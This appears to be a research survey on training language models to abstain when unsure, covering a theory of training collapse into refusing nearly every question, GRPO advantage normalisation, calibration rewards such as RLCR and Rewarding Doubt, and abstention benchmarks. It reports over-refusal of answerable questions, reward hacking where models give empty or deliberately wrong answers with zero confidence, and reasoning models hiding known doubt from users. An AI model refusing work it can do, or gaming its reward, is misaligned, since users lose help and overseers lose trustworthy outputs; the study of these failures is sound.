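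To compare versions with and without a tree at equal compute, the experiment should match the number of tokens they generate. The tree in *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* produces 12 finished replies, four generated from the start and eight branched from those. If every branch starts halfway through, the 12 take about as many generated tokens as eight independent replies, so the versions without a tree should get eight replies per question. The tree still gives the training update more replies to process, so the experiment should also record total computing time.

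The compute used to score candidates should also be counted, as it was in *TSR* (2026). That study searches during the training of agents and estimates the value of each unfinished attempt by sampling continuations to the end. The search improved results substantially using only the final reward, and the compute total included every candidate and trial continuation. At answering time, a trained model that writes one reply should be compared with a frozen model that writes one reply. A separate comparison could then give all the systems the same, larger amount of compute for search.

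The questions should separate facts the model can sometimes recall from facts it lacks. Before training, the researchers could sample, for example, 64 answers to each question and group the questions by how often the model was right. The tree search should help mainly on questions the model occasionally got right. Questions it always got wrong, and questions about invented people, would test abstention. The set should also include questions that take several steps to recall, because a one-name answer has few useful places to branch.

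Training would score all four versions against known answers, so that differences between scorers don't affect the comparison. A follow-up could mark 5% and then 20% of wrong answers as correct, to test whether tree search finds and reinforces more of the scorer's mistakes than independent sampling does.

It is not obvious whether to train a model to abstain after a misleading opening sentence when another branch finds the right answer. Sibling comparisons can reward "I don't know" from that point. This suits a model that will write only one reply, because it can't go back and abstaining is better than guessing. A system that can search at answering time should instead try another branch, and abstain only if the whole tree has no good enough answer. The experiment should test both rules.

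A test of the combination would also need more training runs than most studies so far have used. Terven and colleagues trained each variant three times and warn that this gives limited information about how much results vary by chance. The reported gains from several tree methods are only one to three points, which a test with three runs per variant could easily miss.

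## Why training can end in refusing everything

Some of the models in the experiments above ended up refusing nearly every question. The medical model trained with a penalty of 10 was right to do so, given such a high threshold. But training can also make a model refuse questions it could still answer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens when a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses λ and an abstention earns 0.

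Those rewards work for an agent that knows its chance of being right and decides on each question separately, answering whenever that chance is above λ/(1 + λ). Reinforcement learning instead changes a model's parameters in small steps. The model uses the same parameters for every question, so a step towards refusing one question can make it refuse others.

### How the collapse happens

Suppose the penalty is 4.5, which puts the threshold at 0.82. A fifth of the training questions are easy, and the model gets 95% of them right. The rest are hard, and it gets 25% right. The average reward for answering is +0.73 on an easy question and −3.13 on a hard one, so the model should answer the easy questions and refuse the hard ones.

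In the simplest case, a single adjustable number v sets the probability P of answering any question:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-v}}$$

Answering everything earns an average of −2.36, so training lowers v. Developers usually also penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This penalty acts as an anchor, and β is its weight. Together, the reward and the anchor change v at the rate

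$$\frac{dv}{dt} = P(1-P)\,\big[m - \beta(v - v_0)\big]$$

where m is the average reward for answering (−2.36 here) and v₀ is the original value of v. The factor P(1 − P) multiplies both terms, and it approaches zero as answers become rare. The table uses β = 0.01 and an original model that answers 88% of the time.

| Probability of answering | P(1 − P) | Reward's push towards refusing | Anchor's pull towards answering |
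|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0.105 | 0.247 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.589 | 0.0050 |
| 4.7% | 0.045 | 0.106 | 0.0023 |
| 0.09% | 0.0009 | 0.0021 | 0.00008 |

The anchor's pull weakens as the answer rate falls. Without the shared factor, the pull would stop the fall at about 2.5%. With the factor, the two forces balance only at a rate so low that the model would never answer in practice.

This model uses a single number, v, for all questions, so it has to treat easy and hard ones alike. If each question had its own v, the model would learn to answer the easy questions and refuse the hard ones. Che and colleagues study a case in between, where the model has a signal that distinguishes the questions, but the signal has a limited range and the model has to learn how much weight to give it. Meanwhile, training on the hard questions lowers a component of v that all questions share. By the time the model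 has learned to use the signal, it almost never samples an answer, so it rarely gets the reward for answering an easy question.

The model can eventually stop refusing everything, because the weight on the signal keeps growing. But the weight grows so slowly that this may take much longer than a normal training run.

### Why the average reward still rises

A developer who watches only the average reward will see improvement even as the model collapses into refusing everything. In the example, the original model averages −2.07 per question, a model that refuses everything gets 0, and the ideal policy would average only +0.145. Total refusal therefore achieves 93% of the possible gain. With a single shared v, the average reward during the collapse is roughly −1/t after t units of training time, so it rises quickly and then levels off, like an ordinary learning curve. Che and colleagues prove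 a similar law for their fuller model.

The anchor barely affects this total. For a model that originally answered 88% of the time, the KL divergence of total refusal is about 2.1, which subtracts only 0.02 points at β = 0.01. The standard penalty is this small because it measures how unlikely the new model's replies are under the original model, which already refused sometimes. Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction would work better. That penalty grows without limit as the new model stops giving replies that the original gave, so it would keep the answer rate above a floor roughly proportional to β.

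Che and colleagues give three conditions for the collapse. Removing any one of them prevents it in the models they analyse:

- Answering every training question would lose points on average, because the model's average accuracy is below the answer threshold.
- The decisions on different questions share parameters and depend on a signal with a limited range.
- The model can choose to abstain during training.

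Models' average accuracy on difficult factual questions is often below the threshold. When AA-Omniscience, a test that scores answers +1, −1 or 0, launched in 2025, only three of the more than 36 leading models tested scored above zero.

### How GRPO erases the penalty

GRPO adds a separate problem, because it divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group. Suppose a group of eight contains seven abstentions and one wrong answer. The average reward is −λ/8 and the standard deviation is √7λ/8, so the wrong answer's advantage is

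$$A = \frac{-\lambda + \lambda/8}{\sqrt{7}\,\lambda/8} = -\sqrt{7} \approx -2.65$$

The penalty λ cancels out, so a wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65 whether λ is 1 or 100. A right answer in its place gets +2.65. If the answer has probability q of being right, its average advantage is 2.65 × (2q − 1), which is positive whenever q is above 0.5. The threshold for answering has therefore moved to 0.5, regardless of what the developer intended.

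With a penalty of 4.5, the model should abstain on a question it answers correctly 70% of the time, since answering loses 0.65 points on average. But if only one of the eight replies in a group is an answer, that answer gets an average advantage of +1.06, so GRPO makes answering more likely. When many of the replies are answers, the penalty still has an effect, and training makes answering less likely. The model therefore settles at very roughly one answer per group. On questions with a 50% to 82% chance of success, the group size thus determines how often the model abstains.

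This flaw brings back some of the wrong answers that the penalty was meant to remove, but it doesn't prevent the collapse on questions the model has less than a 50% chance of answering correctly. GRPO speeds up the early part of the collapse on those questions. Once every reply in a group is an abstention, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Some training systems discard such groups and sample new ones. Che and colleagues prove that this doesn't change the reward's expected effect per rollout, so the collapse takes fewer updates but the same number of rollouts.

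### Collapse in two language models

To test the theory, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on short factual questions, using a penalty of 4.5. About 80% of the training questions were ones the model usually got wrong, and 20% were ones it got right at least 90% of the time. The model's first token had to be a symbol for either answering or refusing, so the team could read the exact probability that it would answer. They used RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so GRPO's flaw could not have caused the results.

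The team trained the smaller model three times and tested it on 500 easy questions that they had kept out of training. The median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps and was below 0.002% by step 8,000. When the team forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so training had not removed its ability to answer correctly.

In a control run, the team removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 100% in all three repetitions. This is strong evidence that the hard questions caused the refusals on the easy ones. At the end of the main runs, the reward's gradient was zero and the anchor's was less than a billionth. In the control run, the reward's gradient was 108.

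In its only training run, the 7-billion-parameter model started out more cautious than the smaller one, answering only about half of the easy questions when it could abstain. Its median answer probability still collapsed by step 10 and stayed near 0.01% for roughly 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,310 and 7,943, the median recovered to 100%, but the average reached only 65%, so the model still left many easy questions unanswered. The smaller model never recovered within its 8,000 steps.

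These experiments matter more for real systems than the proof does. Che and colleagues extend their theory from a single decision to whole replies, but they state that the extended theorem does not cover an ordinary Transformer, the design behind most language models. The theorem requires separate parameters for the content of answers and refusals, while a Transformer uses the same parameters for both. The experiments used real Transformers, but from only one model family. They also used a question mix chosen to meet the accuracy condition and forced a choice at the first token. They did not test refusals that a model writes in its own words.

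### Runs that did not collapse

TruthRL and TIAR both trained models to abstain without making them refuse everything. Che and colleagues point out that both used a penalty of 1, where the correct threshold is already 0.5, so GRPO's flaw made no difference. They also suggest that answering every training question might not have lost points overall, especially with retrieved documents.

The published results only partly support that suggestion. When TruthRL's Llama model answered everything, it was right just over half the time with documents but well under half from memory. If the training questions were similarly hard, answering everything from memory would have lost points, yet the version trained to abstain still answered about half the questions. Mohamadi and colleagues' medical model is a clearer exception. With a penalty of 2, answering everything would have lost points, but the trained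 model still answered about a fifth of the questions.

These runs probably did not meet the theory's condition that the signal be limited and shared. A model that writes its own refusals can use much more information about a question than the theory's simple signal provides. Wei and colleagues found in TruthRL's training curves that abstentions rose steadily on one group of questions and fell on another, which a general increase in refusals would not produce.

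Short training is a weaker explanation. Pan and colleagues trained TIAR for only 20 steps, about two passes through its training questions, but Che's models collapsed within ten steps. The step counts are hard to compare because the training settings differed.

A penalty of 1 is not enough to prevent collapse, even when the model writes its own refusals. When Gao and colleagues tested TruthRL's reward while developing KARL, a run with a batch size of 64 quickly reached 100% abstention and stopped learning. Runs with larger batches also lost accuracy early on, but less severely. Gao and colleagues call this the abstention trap and trace it to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, where abstaining always gets a positive advantage. These were the most common groups from which the model could learn anything about abstaining. Collapse can also occur at much lower thresholds,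 as it did in one version of Zhang and colleagues' search agent.

### Training a stated confidence instead

Che and colleagues recommend removing "I don't know" from training. The model answers every question and states its confidence, and the system hides answers with confidence below the threshold only after deployment. The training reward for the confidence should be a proper scoring rule, which gives the best average score when the model states the true probability that its answer is correct.

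The Brier score is the usual choice. It penalises the squared difference between the stated confidence c and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is q, the average penalty is

$$q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2 = (c-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The second term on the right doesn't depend on c, so the penalty is lowest at c = q. If the model has a 40% chance of being right, its average penalty is 0.24 when it states 40% confidence, 0.49 when it states 90% and 0.40 when it states 0%. The reward pushes the confidence towards q with strength 2(q − c). Because the model always answers, this push doesn't vanish as it would if answers became rare.

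This guarantee weakens a little when the model writes its confidence as text, because the model has to sample a low number before the reward can reinforce it. Che and colleagues think this is harmless in practice because language models usually start out overconfident. They also warn against cutting off the reward below the answer threshold. In a simulation with a threshold of 0.750, this made the confidence fall to 0.7499 and stop there.

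A model judged only by the Brier score can get a perfect score by giving a useless answer with 0% confidence. When its confidence matches q, the probability that the answer is correct, the expected penalty is q(1 − q), which is zero if the answer is certain to be wrong.

#### RLCR

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close this loophole by adding a reward for being right. Their method is called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR):

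$$R = y - (c-y)^2$$

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With accurate confidence, the average reward is q − q(1 − q) = q², so the model always earns more by choosing an answer more likely to be right. But q² is almost flat near zero, so the model gains little reward by improving on the hardest questions. Che and colleagues therefore recommend giving correctness more weight than the Brier score. With a weight of 2 on correctness, the average becomes q + q².

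Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions with supporting paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions to make the model uncertain. The model reasons, answers, discusses what could be wrong and states a confidence from 0 to 1. They used GRPO without an anchor and without dividing by the standard deviation.

The table gives accuracy and calibration error on HotpotQA and six other question sets. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers sorted by confidence, weighted by group size.

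| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Rewarded abstention | 62.1% | 0.31 | 54.0% | 0.35 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

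MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, a news article on the work, says RLCR cut calibration error by up to 90%. That matches the result on HotpotQA, where the error was 0.37 with the correctness reward and 0.03 with RLCR. On the other datasets, the error fell by about half, and stated confidence was still off by an average of 21 percentage points. For Qwen3 8B, a newer model, the error on HotpotQA fell less, from 0.36 to 0.23.

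The comparison with rewarded abstention isn't quite fair, because Damani and colleagues told the model trained that way never to abstain during the test and asked it to state its confidence, which it had not learned to do. The result shows that rewarding abstention doesn't teach a model to state its confidence, but it provides little evidence about how well the model abstains.

Good calibration also isn't enough for good abstention. A model that is right 60% of the time would have no calibration error if it stated 60% for every question, but that wouldn't help the system choose which answers to withhold. RLCR's AUROC was 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the other datasets, so its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only moderately well.

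Most of the improvement came from the reward. When the model did not discuss what could be wrong, it used less than half as many tokens, and its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. Asking the model trained on correctness alone to discuss its uncertainty lowered that model's calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. A more recent method, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses the confidence a model states while reasoning.

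Damani and colleagues also confirmed the Brier score's loophole. A model trained on that score alone learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

#### Rewarding Doubt

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used a logarithmic score instead. A right answer given with confidence c scores log c and a wrong one scores log(1 − c), so the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as c approaches 1. To keep the score finite, the paper limited c to a range that stops just short of 0 and 1.

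If the same update also trained the answers, the logarithmic score could reward deliberate mistakes. Suppose a right answer adds one point and the score uses natural logarithms. A model with accurate confidence would then score higher on average by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong than by giving an honest one with less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues saw this in a small guessing game, where the model learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence every time. When trained with the Brier score instead, it guessed correctly 34.4% of the time. This collapse doesn't always happen in practice. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the logarithmic score reached 59.5% accuracy.

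*Rewarding Doubt* avoids the problem by generating the answer first and training only the confidence score that follows, a whole number from 0 to 10. The main experiment used Llama 3 8B and trivia questions from TriviaQA. Calibration error fell from 0.35 to 0.02, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, and accuracy stayed at 63%. A probe trained on the model's activations was about as well calibrated but had a lower AUROC (0.82).

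The results on new kinds of question were mixed. On medical exam questions, calibration error fell from 0.45 to 0.11. On common-sense questions it stayed at about 0.29, although AUROC improved from 0.54 to 0.64. Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested only models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, and the method can't improve a model's answers.

#### Applying the threshold

Che and colleagues measured what happens when a system hides low-confidence answers, which neither RLCR nor *Rewarding Doubt* did. They used the same question mix that had caused the collapse and a correctness weight of 2. A small added component estimated confidence from the model's activations. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of easy questions with confidence above the 82% threshold rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%. In one run with the larger model, it reached 98%. The model did not state its confidence in words,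 so these results may not carry over directly to RLCR.

Training a model to state its confidence protects against one way of refusing everything. But the model can still withhold many right answers if its stated confidence is too low, as happened with Mohamadi and colleagues' confidence method when the penalty was high.

In a tree search, each branch would then end in an answer and a stated confidence. Damani and colleagues found that weighting votes by stated confidence gave higher accuracy than a plain majority vote, so the model could use confidence to choose between branches as well as to decide when to abstain.

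### How to detect a collapse

A developer can check before training whether the model's average accuracy on the training questions is below the answer threshold. If it is, the model may learn to refuse every question. Adding easier questions or starting with a lower penalty for wrong answers would reduce the risk.

During training, the most useful measure is coverage on questions that the original model could answer. The developer could sample many answers to each question before training and set aside those that the model nearly always gets right. If coverage falls on these questions, the developer should force the model to answer them:

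| Coverage on known questions | Accuracy when forced to answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stays high | Stays high | Abstentions fall mainly on other questions |
| Falls | Stays high | The model refuses what it still knows |
| Falls | Falls | The model has lost some of its ability to answer |

Overall coverage is harder to interpret, because it should fall if most of the questions are too hard. Selective accuracy can also mislead, since a model that answers only its ten easiest questions may get all of them right.

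The share of groups in which every reply is an abstention is another warning sign. With eight replies per question, it is 43% when the model answers 10% of the time, and 92% when it answers 1% of the time. At that point, the model learns nothing from most questions. Che's models collapsed within ten steps, so these checks need to start with the first few updates. Waiting for a recovery is risky, and returning to a checkpoint from before the collapse probably takes less compute.

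## Results on new questions and in current models

A model can avoid collapse in training and still abstain badly on questions unlike those it trained on. It may have learned to say "I don't know" in response to certain topics or phrasings without learning to judge its own chance of being right. For instance, RLCR's stated confidence was much less accurate on new question sets than on HotpotQA, the source of its training questions.

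### Measuring abstention

Coverage is the share of questions a model answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right. Over-refusal means abstaining on questions the model could have answered correctly. "Hallucination rate" has two common definitions. Many studies divide the number of wrong answers by the total number of questions. The testing company Artificial Analysis, in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), divides wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not get right, including abstentions.

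The invented counts below show why the choice matters. The original model abstains on 10 of 100 questions, all of which it would have got wrong. After training, it also abstains on 20 questions it used to get wrong and 10 it used to get right. In the last row, it instead withholds a random half of its original answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective accuracy | Over-refusal | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
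|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 40 | 10 | 56% | 0% | 80% |
| After training | 40 | 20 | 40 | 67% | 20% | 33% |
| Random withholding | 25 | 20 | 55 | 56% | 50% | 27% |

Training halved the number of wrong answers but also lost ten right ones. Randomly withholding answers halved the wrong answers too, but it lost 25 right ones and still had the lowest hallucination rate in the last column. A low rate of this kind therefore means little unless the tester also reports how many questions the model got right.

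### What ordinary reinforcement learning does to abstention

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer.

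After training, all four models abstained less often on questions that have no answer. On one set of flawed word problems, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct's abstention rate fell from 30% to 8%. Kalai and colleagues' argument about grading predicts this, because the models got no reward for abstaining.

Shi and colleagues next replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, on which only "I don't know" earned the point. OpenAI's model o3-mini wrote these by removing a condition, making it vague or adding a contradiction. One original problem described a set of consecutive whole numbers starting with 1, and it has no unique answer without that starting point. The model with ordinary training assumed the set had 18 numbers and answered 37, while the model trained on the mixture said it didn't know.

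The table gives percentages after ordinary training and after training on the mixture.

| Model | Unanswerable maths: abstained | Unanswerable factual questions: abstained | Grade-school maths: right | Contest maths (AMC): right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 90 → 88 | 55 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 90 → 85 | 57 → 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 83 → 79 | 15 → 12 |
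| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 80 → 80 | 57 → 47 |

The smallest model abstained on most unanswerable problems only when they made up 30% of the mixture. For the other three models, 10% was enough, though they answered fewer problems correctly.

The reward explains why. Suppose a model thinks a problem has probability u of being unanswerable, and it has probability p of solving the problem if an answer exists. Abstaining earns u on average and answering earns (1 − u)p, so abstaining is better when

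$$p < \frac{u}{1-u}$$

If 10% of the problems are unanswerable and the model can't tell which, it should abstain whenever its chance of solving a problem is below 11%. If half are unanswerable, it should always abstain, so a model that still answers must have learned to spot some of the unanswerable ones. After training with half of the problems unanswerable, Llama's average accuracy on the answerable tests was about 25%, compared with 36% after ordinary training. Some of the loss may also come from faulty training data, since two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's rewritten problems and found that only 87% were correct.

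The factual questions came from the SelfAware dataset, which includes questions such as "Where are all aliens located?" The training problems were all mathematical, so abstention carried over to a new subject. But every factual question in the test was unanswerable, and all the answerable questions were mathematical. A model that said "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100% on them, so the result can't show whether the models still answered factual questions when they had the answer. Nobody can answer the question about aliens, so it also differs from a question about Adam Kalai's birthday, which has an answer that a model may lack.

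### AbstentionBench and longer reasoning

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Pan and colleagues later tested TIAR on the same benchmark. The questions cover unknown answers, false premises, missing facts, personal opinions, events after the model's training, and requests that don't make clear what the user wants. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't given. The main measure is the share of these questions on which the model abstains, either by expressing uncertainty or by pointing out the problem.

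Model size made almost no difference to abstention, with Llama models of 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstaining about equally often on average. Training for long reasoning made abstention worse by an average of 24%, but that figure comes from only two pairs of models, each a reasoning model and the ordinary model it was built from. The reasoning models also did worse on mathematics and science questions with missing information, although they were better at solving complete problems in those subjects.

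Giving s1.1, one of the reasoning models, more tokens to think with raised its accuracy, but its abstention rate on flawed problems stayed level or fell. It often expressed doubt in its reasoning and then gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports the same pattern, in which reasoning models internally recognize that a problem can't be solved but don't tell the user. This suggests that the proposal's extra search won't produce abstention by itself.

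Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar effect in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention improved in most categories while the model learned from examples and preferences, then fell during reinforcement learning on checkable answers. A prompt describing when to abstain raised abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so these results are for an older generation.

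### Training a model to say what is missing

For the dog question, "I need the dog's weight" is a more useful reply than "I don't know." *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) rewarded replies that say what information is missing. Qwen2.5 3B Instruct was trained on 4,600 worked examples, then trained further with GRPO on mathematics problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. On an unanswerable problem, "I don't know" earned 0.3, and a correct explanation of what was missing earned another 0.7. A small judge model compared each explanation with a reference. On an answerable problem, a right answer earned 1, a wrong one earned 0 and "I don't know" lost 1. Correct formatting earned a further point on both kinds of problem.

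The table gives percentages on their main test, which mixes answerable and unanswerable questions.

| Model | Answerable: right | Answerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained and explained correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, original | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |
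| DeepSeek-R1, not retrained | 78.6 | 8.5 | 52.2 | 46.5 |

Abstain-R1 abstained on more unanswerable questions than the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Liang and colleagues conclude that this didn't hurt its performance on answerable questions, because its accuracy on them was 8.4 points higher than the original model's. But the same model trained without unanswerable questions scored another 10.3 points higher and almost never refused an answerable question, while Abstain-R1 refused a fifth of them. When the researchers removed the penalty for such refusals, the share rose to 36.2%.

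The worked examples helped most in teaching the model to give explanations. Reinforcement learning produced a correct explanation for only 8.5% of unanswerable questions without the examples, compared with 50.2% without the explanation reward.

The main test draws largely on the same datasets as the worked examples, so the other two benchmarks, Abstain-QA and SelfAware, are better evidence of transfer. On unanswerable questions, the abstention rate rose from 30.0% to 40.1% on Abstain-QA and from 82.3% to 91.4% on SelfAware. These gains are far smaller than the 58.7 points on the main test, although SelfAware left little room to improve.

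This reward also works partly against the proposal, because it penalises "I don't know" more than a wrong answer whenever the question has an answer. It would therefore teach a model to guess Kalai's birthday. It trains the model to recognise defects in a question rather than gaps in its own memory.

### Short answers and the wording of the prompt

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a variant of GRPO to train two small reasoning models, MiMo 7B and Qwen3 4B, on facts as well as flawed mathematics. For short answers, a right answer earned 1, an abstention 0.1 and a wrong answer 0, so the threshold for answering was a confidence of only 10%. SimpleQA is the better test of new questions because the training data included questions from TriviaQA. The last figure in each cell covers abstentions and any other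 reply that was neither right nor wrong.

| Model | TriviaQA: right / wrong / other | SimpleQA: right / wrong / other |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo 7B, original | 36.5 / 61.5 / 2.0 | 1.9 / 51.1 / 47.0 |
| MiMo 7B, trained | 45.9 / 27.9 / 26.2 | 2.2 / 14.2 / 83.6 |
| Qwen3 4B, original | 33.7 / 65.9 / 0.4 | 2.7 / 70.6 / 26.7 |
| Qwen3 4B, trained | 45.4 / 28.9 / 25.7 | 1.8 / 13.0 / 85.2 |

Abstention carried over well to SimpleQA. Wrong answers fell by more than 70% in both models, while the few right answers hardly changed in number. The remaining answers were right only 12% to 13% of the time, just above the 10% threshold. This is consistent with the models' reward, but a user would probably want a much higher threshold.

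In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a model on prompts, half of which told it to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When they tested it without that instruction, its accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero. One possible explanation is that the model almost never sampled "I don't know" during training when the instruction was absent, which is the problem Jha and colleagues saw with Granite. Good results on new topics may depend on instructions the model saw in training. Shi and colleagues included such an instruction with every question, so their models' abstention on SelfAware may depend on it too. Wang and colleagues advise developers to keep the instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that a deployed model receives before each conversation.

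### Long answers need abstention on single claims

Errors accumulate over claims as they do over reasoning steps, so a biography of 20 claims, each 95% likely to be true, will probably contain a mistake. If the model must accept or reject the whole biography, and accepts only when it is at least 50% likely to be entirely correct, it will refuse, and on average the reader loses 19 true claims to avoid one false one. A model that can abstain on single claims could write that James Gadsden signed the 1853 treaty and add that it doesn't know his date of birth. It could also leave the date out, but then the reader couldn't tell that the model was unsure.

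Wang and colleagues used an all-or-nothing reward for long answers, which gave 1 point if a judge model found every claim supported and 0 otherwise. They subtracted up to 0.2 for a lack of detail to discourage very short replies, but this penalty is small enough that a bare reply can still score higher than a detailed one. Suppose a bare reply has a 95% chance of being fully correct and loses the full 0.2, for an average of 0.75. Adding ten details, each 97% likely to be true, removes the penalty but lowers the chance of a fully correct reply to 70%, so the average falls to 0.70. If the reward were instead 1 point for each true claim and −1 for each false one, the ten details would add 9.4 points on average.

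The table shows the average number of claims per reply, calculated from the published claim counts and accuracies. A model with web search judged the claims.

| Model | Biographies: true / false claims | LongFact, various topics: true / false claims |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo 7B, original | 3.8 / 15.9 | 19.7 / 3.6 |
| MiMo 7B, trained | 3.1 / 8.2 | 14.5 / 1.4 |
| Qwen3 4B, original | 4.8 / 11.8 | 20.3 / 2.3 |
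| Qwen3 4B, trained | 6.1 / 1.9 | 14.3 / 0.4 |

After training, Qwen improved greatly on biographies, where most of its original claims were false. On LongFact, where about 90% of its claims were already true, training removed three true claims for every false one. Training shortened the replies, but it didn't cut only the doubtful parts.

The share of biographies in which every claim was true rose from 5.0% to 44.2% for Qwen, but this measure counts a refusal as fully correct. The trained Qwen models refused to write roughly 30% of the biographies, so refusals could account for most of the increase.

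The team tried two other ways to keep replies informative. Rewarding replies for making more claims than the original model's made them longer but less accurate on all three long-form tests. Rewarding replies that a judge found more informative than the original model's didn't noticeably increase the number of claims. A reward that scores each claim separately, as in ReSearch and in Kang and colleagues' work, seems more promising because one wrong detail doesn't lose the reward for the whole reply.

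### How much a prompt can do without training

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, changed only the prompt. They asked the models to state their confidence with each answer, told them the payoffs (+1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know"), and listed five principles, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." With these payoffs, the confidence threshold for answering is 70%.

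The table shows how often three models answered correctly, answered wrongly or abstained on PopQA, where every question has an answer. The percentages are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Plain question | Permission to say "I don't know" | I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 45 / 52 / 3 | 23 / 6 / 71 | 36 / 20 / 44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56 / 44 / 0 | 48 / 23 / 30 | 48 / 23 / 29 |
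| Llama 3 8B | 31 / 66 / 4 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 22 / 23 / 55 |

I-CALM removed about half or more of each model's wrong answers, but also 14% to 29% of its right ones. Simply telling the models they could abstain worked equally well for Gemini but made Llama abstain on nearly every question.

To find out what the models were withholding, Zong and colleagues made them give a best guess after every abstention. They then calculated

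$$J = \text{share of would-be errors withheld} - \text{share of would-be right answers withheld}$$

J is 1 if a model withholds all of its errors and none of its right answers, and 0 if it abstains at random. The trained model in the invented example withholds 60% of its errors and 20% of its right answers, so its J is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. With I-CALM, J was 0.44 for GPT-5 mini, 0.38 for Gemini and 0.49 for Llama.

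The closest competing method had each model state its confidence, then withheld the least confident answers until coverage matched I-CALM's. It scored 0.48, 0.33 and 0.28, so it did better than I-CALM for GPT-5 mini. Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM improved J by an average of 28.7%, but Llama accounts for most of that average.

The models did not really use the payoffs to calculate when to answer. GPT-5 mini's answers were right 64% of the time, below the 70% threshold that each one should have met. In a version without the principles, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 should have pushed the threshold above 99%, but the share of its answers that were wrong stayed at about 42%. When "I don't know" earned 40 points and a right answer only 1, the model should have abstained every time, yet it still gave about two thirds of the answers it would have got right. This agrees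 with Mohamadi and colleagues' finding that stated penalties alone have limited influence.

Training to abstain should at least beat a prompt of this kind on the same model and questions, but most of the training studies don't include such a strong comparison. Abstain-R1 comes closer, because Liang and colleagues also tested the original 3B model with five worked examples in the prompt. The examples raised abstention on unanswerable questions from 9% to 59%, most of the way to the 68% reached by training. The trained model also got more answerable questions right, 57% against 50% for the prompted model.

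### Current models on AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience is a benchmark of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The best models scored only slightly above zero in November 2025 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon now leads with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The newer scores are for version 1.1, from October 2026, which dropped questions that had become too easy. Removing them lowered most scores.

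The leaders reach these scores in different ways. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but judging by its net score, it answered about 22% of all questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% right and only 5% wrong, judging by its net score and its 11% hallucination rate. Per hundred questions, Fable gave about nine more right answers than Gemini and 17 more wrong ones. Fable is the better choice only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than roughly half the benefit of a right one.

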